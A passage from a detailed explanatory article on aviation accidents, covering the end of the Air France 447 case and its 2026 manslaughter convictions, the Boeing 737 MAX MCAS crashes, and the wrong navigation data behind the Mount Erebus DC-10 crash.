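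These cases suggest that failing to use the procedure and doubting the stall warning were ordinary reactions to this fault, but that holding the nose up for so long was not. The comparison is limited because BEA chose cases for which it had crew reports and recorded data, and it knew of others that it could not study.

### BEA's causes and recommendations

According to BEA, the accident began with the icing and the disconnection of the autopilot. The pilot flying then made inputs that destabilised the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it. The pilot monitoring noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. The crew then did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and they never diagnosed the stall once it had happened. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that BEA's chief investigator,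 Alain Bouillard, made the same point when he presented the report.

Most items on this list concern the crew, but BEA's analysis traced several of them to the displays and training. BEA made 41 recommendations, 25 of them new in the final report, according to DW. Flying's *The Final Chapter* says BEA called for clearer messages about the condition of the flight instruments and a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. BEA also wanted better training. Manufacturers later worked on backup speed displays, which address the loss of airspeed readings itself.

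Airbus and Air France knew about the weakness of the pitot probes before the accident. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, modifications that included new pitot equipment had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator, EASA, had reviewed earlier icing events and confirmed how serious the failure was, but decided not to require the probes to be replaced.

### The criminal case

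French courts took almost 17 years to decide whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of a crime, and they reached different answers. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019. Two years later the Paris appeal court overruled them and sent both companies to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both, finding errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed the acquittal so that the appeals procedure could run its full course, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009 crash* (2026).

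On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to the key points issued by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026).

The Cour d'appel de Paris listed four faults by Airbus in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). The first concerned the cockpit messages. The judges held that a general message explaining the origin of the failure, displayed within seconds, would have allowed the crew to react properly. In their view, Airbus should have introduced such a message as soon as incidents affecting all three pitot tubes began.

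They also faulted Airbus for not introducing its stall-recovery procedure before the accident. Experts had told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain returned. The other two faults were in Airbus's response to earlier incidents. It had kept the failure rated "major", when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the regulator to require changes or ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to inform airlines.

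Air France trained its pilots inadequately and made poor use of their experience. Its crews had reported repeated pitot icing in 2008 and 2009, but the airline had not used those reports to prepare other pilots.

The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident and so broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the deaths. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). AFP also quoted the court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". In its own list of faults, the court was more measured and described each one as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths.

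In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which would review the legal questions. Airbus noted that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions, the 2019 dismissal and the acquittal. Claims Journal reported that Air France is also appealing. By early December 2026, there was no report of a decision from the Court of Cassation. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the convictions.

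The judgment and BEA's report conflict less than the headlines suggest. BEA does not assign blame, and it listed the pilots' actions because they were part of the sequence of events. The court asked whether negligence by the companies had contributed to those actions. Both considered the lack of a clear message important. The trial court and the appeal court disagreed on the harder question of whether such a message and better training would have changed the outcome.

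BEA's study of earlier events supports the appeal court on the failed diagnosis. If none of thirteen other crews used the procedure, the flight 447 crew's failure to use it is poor evidence that they were unusually bad pilots. The study gives the court less support on the sustained nose-up inputs, because the other crews had no message either and still kept control. A prompt to set 5 degrees of pitch might well have stopped the pilot flying from pulling back, but it is hard to be as certain as the court was because BEA never established why he kept doing so.

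## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Unlike the computers on Air France 447, which rejected false readings and left the pilots to fly, the computers on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft accepted a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane and repeatedly lowered the nose while the pilots tried to raise it. Each aircraft had a second vane that worked, but the function that lowered the nose did not use it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

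That function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at large angles of attack they tend to push the nose up. According to KNKT, Boeing added MCAS so that the control forces would meet the certification rules and the aircraft would handle enough like its predecessor that pilots needed no new simulator training. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was too large, MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also turn the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, using switches on the control wheel until they no longer have to push or pull on the control column to hold the nose steady.

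### A replacement vane with a hidden error

The fault on Lion Air 610 came from a repair. In the days before the crash, amber flags had repeatedly replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display because a circuit in the left angle-of-attack sensor failed in the cold. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. The computers had detected the old sensor's fault but did not detect the new one's, because the new sensor's values looked valid.

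A repair shop in Florida, Xtra Aerospace, had rebuilt the replacement vane a year earlier. KNKT reported that the error could have come from a switch on one of the shop's measuring instruments. With the switch set to "relative", the instrument subtracts a fixed amount from every reading. In a demonstration, a technician used it in this mode to set both electrical sensors inside a vane, and both came out 25 degrees wrong. The vane would still have passed its final tests, which used the same instrument with the same offset. Comparing the two sensors would not have revealed the error either, because their readings agreed.

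A test on the aircraft should have found the error. The engineer moves the vane to three known positions and reads the angle from a computer. The check is independent because an alignment pin and mechanical stops set the positions. When the NTSB and Boeing tried it with a vane deliberately misaligned by about 33 degrees, the computer showed -31.9 degrees instead of zero. The engineer in Denpasar reported a satisfactory result but recorded no values, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that the test had succeeded.

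### From one vane to five systems

The false angle affected at least five systems on Lion Air 610, and most of them gave the pilots a symptom of their own.

| System | What the false angle did | What the pilots saw or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Left air data computer | Distorted the correction for airflow around the static ports | Captain's speed and altitude too low; "IAS DISAGREE" (indicated airspeed) and "ALT DISAGREE" (altitude) messages |
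| Left stall-warning computer | Indicated a stall | Stick shaker; false minimum speed on the captain's display |
| Captain's flight director | Changed the pitch guidance | Bars 1 degree nose-down, against 13 degrees nose-up on the first officer's side |
| Elevator feel system | Changed the column forces as if near a stall | "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light |
| MCAS | Turned the stabilizer nose-down | Turning trim wheel, heavy column, falling nose |

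MCAS ran in only one of the two flight control computers at a time, and that computer used only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one after the aircraft was powered up. Lion Air 610 was the first flight of the day, so MCAS used the faulty left vane. If the right-hand computer had been running MCAS, the captain's column would still have shaken, but MCAS would have received a correct angle of attack.

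Two features of the design made a false activation hard to stop. On a 737, pulling the column back normally cuts off nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the measured angle remained too large, so a vane stuck at a false high angle could trigger it repeatedly.

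At low speed, one MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds at the rate KNKT gives (0.81 degrees in three seconds). With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so a pilot had to trim for longer than MCAS had run to undo its effect.

### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 in the morning, with the captain flying. During the take-off run, the first officer called 80 knots. The two airspeed displays showed 79 and 81 knots, so this routine cross-check revealed no problem, although the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes already differed by 21 degrees.

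The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Nine seconds later the first officer reported that the airspeed readings disagreed. The captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's showed 173. Half a minute after that, the altitude readings also disagreed, at 340 and 570 feet.

The first officer asked the controller for their altitude, and the controller answered 900 feet, while the two displays read 790 and 1,040 feet. The controller's figure came from the aircraft's own transponder. It fell between the two readings, so it did not clearly support either one. Investigators who later re-enacted the flight in a simulator suggested that controllers start such answers with "Your aircraft is reporting altitude as", to remind crews where the number comes from.

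A minute and a half later the first officer asked for their speed. The controller gave a ground speed of 322 knots, while the displays showed 306 and 318. Because of wind, the crew could not tell from this figure which display was right. But they received it just as an automatic voice was announcing "airspeed low", and an aircraft with a ground speed of 322 knots in light winds is not flying dangerously slowly. The crew therefore had some independent evidence that the alert was false, so KNKT's conclusion that the radar could give them no additional data seems too strong.

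The captain correctly suspected unreliable airspeed and asked for the memory items. The first officer did not perform them, and three minutes and 40 seconds passed before he found the checklist. The checklist suited the situation poorly because it required the crew to compare the speeds once the aircraft was trimmed and stable, which MCAS prevented. A speed also counted as unreliable only if it differed by more than 20 knots from the value in a table, and the two displays were about 15 knots apart. The speed error was small and almost harmless, but it led the crew to spend much of the flight on an airspeed procedure while the danger came from the stabilizer.

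MCAS first activated when the flaps came up, and it trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. The crew then retracted them, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS activated again. For the next five minutes the captain trimmed the nose back up after each activation and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He did not tell the first officer how much he was trimming, and KNKT could not determine whether he was aware of it. The first officer was reading the checklist and answering the controller. The crew had reported a "flight control problem" but had not declared an emergency, and after that report the controller gave them eight heading instructions.

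The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without explaining the need to keep trimming. Over the following 50 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to fully nose-down. The first officer pulled the column with a force of up to 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull. Meanwhile, the captain was telling the controller that he could not determine their altitude because the instruments all differed. The first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied "it's ok". The recording ended a minute after the handover.

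KNKT also found that the first officer's training records described earlier trouble identifying checklists and flying by hand, and that the two pilots worked on separate tasks with little coordination. But the captain had countered more than twenty MCAS activations, so the aircraft was still controllable when he handed it over to the first officer.

### The same aircraft the evening before

Another Lion Air crew had already flown this aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same vane and landed safely. The stick shaker began at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. MCAS activated repeatedly after the crew retracted the flaps.

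The captain on that flight mentioned in his briefing that an engineer had just replaced the left vane. When the warnings began, he held the nose at 15 degrees with take-off thrust, then gave control to the first officer. This left him free to compare the displays. The standby instrument agreed with the first officer's display, so he concluded that his own was wrong.

A third pilot, qualified on the MAX but travelling off duty, was sitting behind them and noticed the aircraft diving as the captain looked down for the checklist. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognised a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which the trim motor runs when it should not, and switched off the motor's power. When he later restored the power, the problem returned, so he switched the motor off again. The crew turned the stabilizer by hand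 for the rest of the flight.

The third pilot had the same instruments as the others but more attention to spare, because he was neither flying nor reading a checklist. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the safe landing, because the captain also knew about the new vane and had handed over the flying early. Even with these advantages, the crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to identify the problem, according to KNKT.

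What they learned did not reach the next crew. The captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and the feel-pressure light in the aircraft's log. He did not mention the stick shaker, which he thought the other faults had caused, or that he had used switches to stop the trim. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the captain's air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector, neither of which could correct the vane, and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning. The cockpit recording from flight 610 contains no discussion of the previous flight's problems.

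### The missing alert

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show the pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" message if the readings from its angle-of-attack vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. On Lion Air 610, the readings differed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight, but no message appeared. The display software, written for Boeing by another company, activated the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, but Lion Air had not.

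Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing message did not affect safety and planned to correct the software in 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing review board confirmed that judgement, though the company brought the correction forward. Boeing argued that pilots could fly safely using speed, attitude, altitude and engine thrust. The only instruction in the checklist for the message was to expect possible errors in speed and altitude.

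This argument is somewhat persuasive for the accident flight, where another message might only have added to the confusion. But pilots trained on earlier 737s knew the message and had no reason to think it was disabled, so they could have taken its absence to mean that the vanes agreed. KNKT considered that the crew had lost valid information about their situation.

The argument is much weaker for the night before. KNKT thought the Denpasar crew would most likely have written the message in the log had it appeared. The maintenance procedure for "AOA DISAGREE" includes measuring the vane's angle, whereas the procedures for disagreeing speeds and altitudes require only a visual inspection of the vane. An engineer with hours to inspect the aircraft on the ground could therefore have found the error. Boeing had assessed the message as an aid to pilots in flight and seems to have undervalued its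 use in maintenance.

### Ethiopian 302

The second crash happened even though pilots had received new instructions. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described the symptoms of a false angle of attack reading and instructed crews to switch off the stabilizer trim motor and leave it off.

Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, described the recorded sequence of events on Ethiopian 302 in testimony to the US Senate (Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX*). Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right vane's. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, which the captain only partly countered. He fully countered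 a second activation, but the nose-down trim left over from the first remained. The pilots discussed the cut-out switches and then apparently used them.

They had found the right procedure after only two MCAS activations, sooner than the Lion Air crew that landed safely. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when they cut power to the trim motor, and they had to keep pulling on the column. They reported that trimming by hand did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief nose-up trim movements made with the electric switches, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the nose dropped.

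Investigators disagreed about what made the signal faulty. The Ethiopian investigators attributed it to electrical faults that had existed since the aircraft was built and made the sensor's heater fail. The NTSB (2023) said the evidence did not support this explanation. It had concluded that an object, most likely a bird, struck the vane and broke it off. It also complained that the Ethiopians' final report left out the evidence it had supplied.

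The NTSB had also objected a month earlier that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human factors. Ethiopia had neither adopted the agency's latest comments nor attached them to the report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The BEA raised similar concerns and wanted more analysis of why the crew had not used the unreliable-airspeed procedure before MCAS activated, had trimmed too little and had left the thrust high as the aircraft accelerated. The Ethiopian report also criticised the lack of MCAS documentation for crews. The NTSB called this criticism misleading because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash.

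The cause of the bad signal matters for prevention because a factory electrical defect could affect other new aircraft, while a bird can hit any vane. It matters less for judging MCAS, which would have responded to the same false angle in either case. The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS's role.

### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered a false MCAS activation during certification. It rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, which was two levels below "catastrophic". The rating depended on what pilots would do. Sumwalt listed four assumptions that Boeing applied to all its flight-control assessments:

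- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force on the column, for instance by trimming.
- They would follow the memory procedures that they had learned in training.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. According to KNKT, Boeing also relied on guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds.

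Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. But the tests did not simulate a false angle of attack, so the stick shaker did not activate, the airspeed and altitude readings did not disagree, and the pilots had only a trim problem to handle. The crews of the accident flights had to identify the same problem amid several warnings, some of which began before MCAS activated.

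When Boeing first assessed the hazard in 2012, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Four years later Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, with a limit of 2.5 degrees, and kept the "major" rating. Boeing's documents record a new simulator evaluation at low speed, which rated the hazard as "minor", but KNKT concluded that no simulator test had covered a false activation to the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to trim out each movement completely.

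None of the three crews behaved quite as Boeing had assumed. During the first activation on Lion Air 610, the captain pulled the column back in less than two seconds but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The previous evening's crew also pulled back quickly, then took minutes to recognise a runaway stabilizer. The Ethiopian captain trimmed early but not far enough. Most of these responses were only part of what Boeing expected, and because MCAS kept restarting, a partial response left an error that could build up.

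The "major" rating affected the design. KNKT explains that a more serious rating, "hazardous", would have required a detailed analysis of how individual parts could fail, which could have exposed the dependence on one vane. It would also have lowered the acceptable failure rate from one in 100,000 flight hours to one in 10 million. KNKT roughly estimated that vanes on the MAX had failed once in a million hours, which was acceptable for a major hazard but ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

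That estimate is based on a single failure in a young fleet. KNKT also reports 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million hours on all 737s, or about one in 10 million hours, which is right at the stricter limit. The data therefore do not clearly show that the vane was too unreliable. KNKT argues more convincingly that a single sensor, however reliable, should generally not be able to cause a hazardous failure.

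Boeing analysed cases in which both vanes failed, but it treated the two failures as independent and so found the combination improbable enough to meet the safety requirements. However, a single failed vane was enough to trigger MCAS. The crew was the remaining safeguard, and the same failure made the crew less effective because it also shook the control column and altered the displays. The probability that the pilots would miss the problem, used in the earlier calculation, was therefore not fixed. It was higher with a bad vane than with the clean trim fault that Boeing could test in a simulator.

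The NTSB reached a similar conclusion. Sumwalt told the Senate that Boeing's assessment "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. The agency compared the crews' difficulties to those on Air France 447, where a series of messages had also hidden a single cause. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for all the alerts that could accompany a failure, to require the same of other manufacturers, and to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

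Boeing's assumptions had some basis. Pilots were already expected to know the runaway stabilizer procedure from memory, and one crew used it to save the aircraft. KNKT replied that Boeing had not covered the procedure again in the training for pilots moving to the MAX, and that nothing in the cockpit linked the unwanted trim to it. The manuals available to the Lion Air crews did not mention MCAS. Better-prepared pilots might well have survived both accidents, as the NTSB's and BEA's comments on crew performance imply. But the safe flight shows only that recovery was possible. Boeing's rating required crews to recover reliably and quickly, and even the crew that saved the aircraft was not quick.

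### How Boeing changed MCAS

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the Ethiopian crash. In November 2020 the FAA cleared it to return to service in the United States once airlines had installed new software and trained their pilots.

MCAS now compares both vanes. With the flaps up, a difference of more than 5.5 degrees disables it for the rest of the flight, and the crew gets an indication that it is off. The vanes were about 21 degrees apart on Lion Air 610 and 59 on Ethiopian 302, so the new software would have kept MCAS from activating on either flight. Boeing also addressed the two assumptions that had failed most clearly. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and it cannot move the stabilizer beyond the point where the pilots can control the nose with the column alone. If the comparison does not detect a false angle, the crew should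 face a single movement that they can overcome by pulling back.

Two vanes are too few to identify the faulty one by majority vote, but turning MCAS off when they disagree is reasonable because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. Comparing the vanes would not reveal an error if both were wrong by the same amount. The repair error suspected on Lion Air 610 is unlikely to cause this, even if it affected both sides, because the investigators found that the size of the resulting error was essentially random.

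The redesign does less about the other effects of a faulty vane. The captain's airspeed, altitude and stick shaker still depend on the left vane, so a crew could again take off with a shaking column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. They would now also see "AOA DISAGREE", and MCAS would stay off. A later enhanced angle-of-attack system adds another estimate to compare with the vanes' readings.

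## Wrong navigation data at Mount Erebus and Cali

Comparing two vanes or three pitot tubes can reveal a bad sensor, but not that the aircraft is heading for the wrong place. On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus in clear air, killing all 257 people on board. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The sensors on both aircraft worked, and both navigation computers steered accurately towards the point selected in their memory, but the pilots thought that point was somewhere else.

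### A waypoint that moved

The DC-10 used inertial navigation to fly itself along a list of waypoints, each stored as a latitude and longitude. On Air New Zealand's scheduled routes a cassette loaded the list, but crews on Antarctic flights typed it in from a printed flight plan. The last waypoint before the aircraft turned for home was called McMurdo, after the American base on Ross Island. Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano, is on the same island.

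That waypoint had four positions in less than three years. The judge Peter Mahon traced them in the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981).

| Flights | Longitude | Place |
|---|---|---|
| February 1977 | 166°48′ E | Williams Field, the airfield near the base |
| Late 1977 | 166°41′ E | A radio beacon near the base |
| 1978 to 21 November 1979 | 164°48′ E | McMurdo Sound, west of Ross Island |
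| 28 November 1979 | 166°58′ E | The TACAN, a military navigation beacon |

The waypoint moved to 164°48′ when the airline put its flight plans on a computer. The airline's chief navigator testified that he had copied the out-of-date airfield position, typed a 4 instead of a 6, and missed the error when he checked the screen. Mahon thought it more likely that the navigation staff had moved the waypoint on purpose, because the new position gave a sensible route down the Sound. But he made no firm finding, because the plan still carried the old position's heading and distance of 188.9 degrees and 337 miles, instead of the 191 degrees and 343 miles needed for the new one.

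Whatever its origin, the wrong figure was safer than the right one because it took aircraft over flat sea ice, close to the route that military aircraft used. The officially approved route passed almost directly over the volcano and was safe only at high altitude.

On 14 November, two weeks before the accident, a Captain Simpson flew to Antarctica and noticed that the waypoint lay about 27 miles west of the TACAN. He suggested that the airline tell its crews. Captain R. T. Johnson, who received his report, said he had understood Simpson to mean that the waypoint would be better placed at the TACAN. Johnson also said he had thought this would move it only 2.1 miles, too little to be worth mentioning to the next crew.

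The two distances come from the same piece of geometry. Lines of longitude converge towards the pole, so at 77°53′ south one degree of longitude covers

60 × cos(77.88°) ≈ 12.6 nautical miles

A move from 166°48′ to 166°58′, ten minutes of longitude, is 2.1 miles. The actual move, from 164°48′ to 166°58′, was two degrees and ten minutes, or 27.3 miles, but it changed only two digits on the printed plan.

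Airline staff entered the new longitude at about 1:40 a.m. on 28 November. Flight 901 left Auckland at about 8 a.m., and nobody had told its crew about the change.

### What the crew expected

Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Greg Cassin had attended a briefing on 9 November, where they saw a flight plan with the old longitude. The recorded commentary described a direct route over Erebus at 16,000 feet, but three of the charts and diagrams displayed showed a track down McMurdo Sound. A slide that was supposed to show the approach to Erebus was taken from an aircraft flying the other way. Nobody gave the pilots a map of the terrain with the computer's track drawn on it.

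The two official inquiries disagree about another document. The chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, stated that the briefing included a diagram of the direct track that showed no terrain (Chippindale (1980), in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139*). Mahon concluded that this diagram had never been among the 1979 documents.

Collins's wife and two daughters testified that he had worked on maps at home the evening before the flight. One daughter remembered a ruler or measuring equipment, and both said he had told them that the aircraft would fly down McMurdo Sound. Mahon inferred that Collins had plotted the track from the coordinates he had noted at the briefing. The atlas he took with him was never found, so no document confirms the inference, but his flying supports it. Shortly before the crash he deliberately re-engaged the computer's track at low altitude, which an experienced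 captain would hardly have done if he had known where it led.

### The flight to the new point

Controllers at McMurdo reported cloud at about 2,000 feet, with visibility of 40 miles below it. About 40 miles from the base, Collins found a gap in the cloud, took over from the navigation computer and descended in two wide circles. He then locked the aircraft back onto its programmed track and levelled off at 1,500 feet. At 12:50 local time the DC-10 hit the lower slope of Erebus at 1,467 feet and about 260 knots.

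Chippindale's team recovered the memory of one navigation computer. The crew had entered the plan exactly as printed, and all three inertial units were within their permitted accuracy. The aircraft struck the mountain about a mile and a half from its planned track. Comparing the three units would have shown that they agreed, because each was measuring the aircraft's position correctly.

The ground proximity warning sounded six and a half seconds before impact. The system relied on the downward-pointing radio altimeter, so it could not detect the slope ahead. The terrain began to rise at a 300-foot ice cliff, and the system delayed its warning briefly after such a step to avoid false alarms. The crew called for full power. When Chippindale's investigators recreated the approach in a simulator, experienced pilots could not avoid the collision. A pilot who had rehearsed could escape, but only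 with an extreme manoeuvre.

### Sector whiteout

Passengers' photographs, some taken seconds before the impact, show clear air and distant shorelines on both sides. Yet none of the five people on the flight deck mentioned seeing the mountain. One of them was the flight's commentator, Peter Mulgrew, an experienced Antarctic explorer.

Whiteout can occur in clear air. It needs only a uniformly white surface and diffuse light that casts no shadows. Light passes through the cloud and reflects repeatedly between the snow and the white underside of the cloud until it comes from every direction. Slopes and hollows lose the shading that makes them visible, and snow and cloud can merge so that the horizon disappears. In a "sector whiteout", this happens in only part of the view. On flight 901, it happened ahead of the aircraft while the view to the sides stayed clear. Whiteout misleads the eyes directly,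 unlike the inner-ear illusions that give pilots a false sense of turning or tilting.

The conditions on 28 November were well suited to whiteout. The sun was behind the aircraft, and an unbroken layer of cloud extended ahead to the mountain. The snow slope began at 13 degrees and grew steeper until it disappeared into the cloud. According to Mahon, the pilots would have seen what looked like a flat white plain stretching ahead for many miles, which is how McMurdo Sound should have looked.

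A pilot who thought he was in the Sound could also mistake the land on either side for the capes that border it. Cape Bird lay about 10 miles to the right and Cape Tennyson about 13 miles to the left, each with a thin strip of black rock at the shoreline. The Sound is about 32 miles across at its narrowest, noticeably wider than the gap between these shorelines, but whiteout makes distance hard to judge.

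An Australian air force crew showed Mahon the effect on the first anniversary of the accident. They flew him towards a snow ridge about 200 feet high that he had seen clearly in sunshine on the two previous days. Under low cloud, he could still make out its top next to an outcrop of black rock. When he raised a hand to hide the rock, the ridge disappeared and the snow looked level.

The view from the cockpit, normally a good independent check on a navigation computer, was ambiguous, and the pilots filled in what was missing with what they believed about the route. Ross Day, a psychology professor who testified to the commission, thought whiteout alone might explain why they failed to see the slope, but he gave great weight to the "mental set" that the briefing and flight documents had created. When the pilots checked their position on the map and through the windscreen, they were in effect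 relying on the old flight plan both times.

### Checks that could have exposed the change

The simplest check was to compare the new flight plan with the old one, figure by figure, but the pilots had little reason to do so. Airline pilots testified that these coordinates were standard and that the company notified crews of any change to a standard route. Comparing the headings and distances would apparently not have helped, because those in the old plan had never been corrected to match its coordinates.

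Plotting the new coordinates on a map would have revealed the discrepancy. Chippindale found that the most detailed full map available on the day had a scale of 1:3,000,000, at which 27 nautical miles is a small but visible 17 millimetres or so. A line through the middle of Ross Island would have been hard to miss. But the maps had no computer track printed on them, and another chart handed out that morning showed two routes, both passing west of the island. Mahon saw no reason for the crew to plot the route again when Collins had done it the night before.

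A panel continuously displayed latitude and longitude in flight. Mahon agreed that the crew could have used it to find their position to within a few miles, but argued that they had no reason to. Pilots used the panel to check that the computers were working, he said, and normally found their position from the distance left to the next waypoint. Chippindale criticised the crew for not doing more to check where they were.

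The distance reading was a poor substitute. Collins could use the remaining distance to find the aircraft's position along the line he had drawn, but only by assuming that the aircraft was on that line, which was what was in doubt. The old and new routes from Cape Hallett, the previous waypoint, differed in length by only about six miles, so the reading would have looked normal on either route.

The best independent evidence of the navigation error may have been the aircraft's poor contact with McMurdo. The crew tried several times to reach the base on short-range radio, with little success. Their distance-measuring equipment did not lock onto the TACAN for any useful period, and the base's radar never picked them up. All of these need a clear line of sight, which an aircraft in the Sound should have had, but Erebus was in the way. However, radios fail for many reasons, and a longer-range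 radio that did not need a line of sight was still working, so the crew could treat the poor contact as a nuisance. The aircraft's weather radar might also have revealed the error. Experts from the manufacturer told Chippindale that it would have shown the high ground clearly, although nobody had approved it as a navigation aid.

Controllers at McMurdo might also have caught the change, because they had plotted the old waypoint from an earlier flight plan. But the plan Air New Zealand radioed to them on 28 November gave the word "McMurdo" instead of the coordinates. The airline blamed a wrongly entered computer symbol. Mahon thought staff had hidden the change deliberately because they expected the Americans to object.

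### Two inquiries and two appeals

Chippindale gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to see, while the crew was unsure of its position. He relied heavily on the altitude rules, which set a minimum of 16,000 feet until the aircraft had passed McMurdo, then 6,000 feet in a defined area to the south and only in good visibility. He also cited the cockpit recording, in which he believed the two flight engineers had voiced growing alarm. He acknowledged that the airline had changed the flight plan without telling the crew, but reported no evidence that the earlier version had misled them. He agreed under questioning at the Royal Commission that the crew had been mistaken about where their route led.

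Mahon, the sole member of that commission, heard evidence over 75 days. He found that much of the recorded conversation behind the pilots was too unclear to support Chippindale's reading of it, and that neither pilot had expressed doubt about the aircraft's position. He also concluded that the minimum altitudes were mostly not applied in practice. Briefing staff had told crews in 1978 and 1979 that they could descend to any height the American controllers approved. The airline had also paid to distribute 978,620 copies of a publication in which the president of McDonnell Douglas, the DC-10's maker, described flying at about 3,000 feet.

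NZHistory quotes Mahon as identifying a "single dominant and effective cause", which was that airline officials had programmed the aircraft to fly at Erebus and had not told the crew. He blamed individuals less than the airline's administration, which had written down almost none of its decisions about the waypoint. *Chippindale Report*, on the memorial website erebus.co.nz, is sympathetic to Mahon and argues that Chippindale misunderstood the whiteout. He described the slope as looking like an area of limited visibility, but the danger was that it looked like open, level ground.

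Mahon's account explains more of the pilots' behaviour, especially their decision to re-engage the computer's track. But it goes too far in implying that they had no sign of trouble. Shortly before the warning sounded, with 26 miles to run, Collins said "we'll have to climb out of this", so something about the view ahead had begun to trouble him. Mahon also accepted that flying higher would have saved the aircraft, whatever data the computer held. But if the airline had in practice abandoned its minimum altitude, the crew had already lost that safeguard when they left Auckland.

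The court cases that followed were about a different part of Mahon's report, in which he rejected the airline's explanation of the change as invented and accused its witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies" that followed a prearranged plan. He also ordered Air New Zealand to pay NZ$150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry. New Zealand's Court of Appeal quashed that order in December 1981. The court held that Mahon had no authority to find that there had been organised deception; Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster* summarises this as Mahon exceeding his terms of reference. The court also held that he had breached natural justice, the principle that people facing a serious accusation must have a fair chance to answer it.

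Mahon appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, and lost in 1983. According to Lawlink (2020), the judges accepted that he was entitled to find some of the airline officers' evidence false. They rejected the idea of a conspiracy and agreed that he had failed to observe natural justice. Neither court was deciding what had caused the crash, so his conclusions about the pilots stood.

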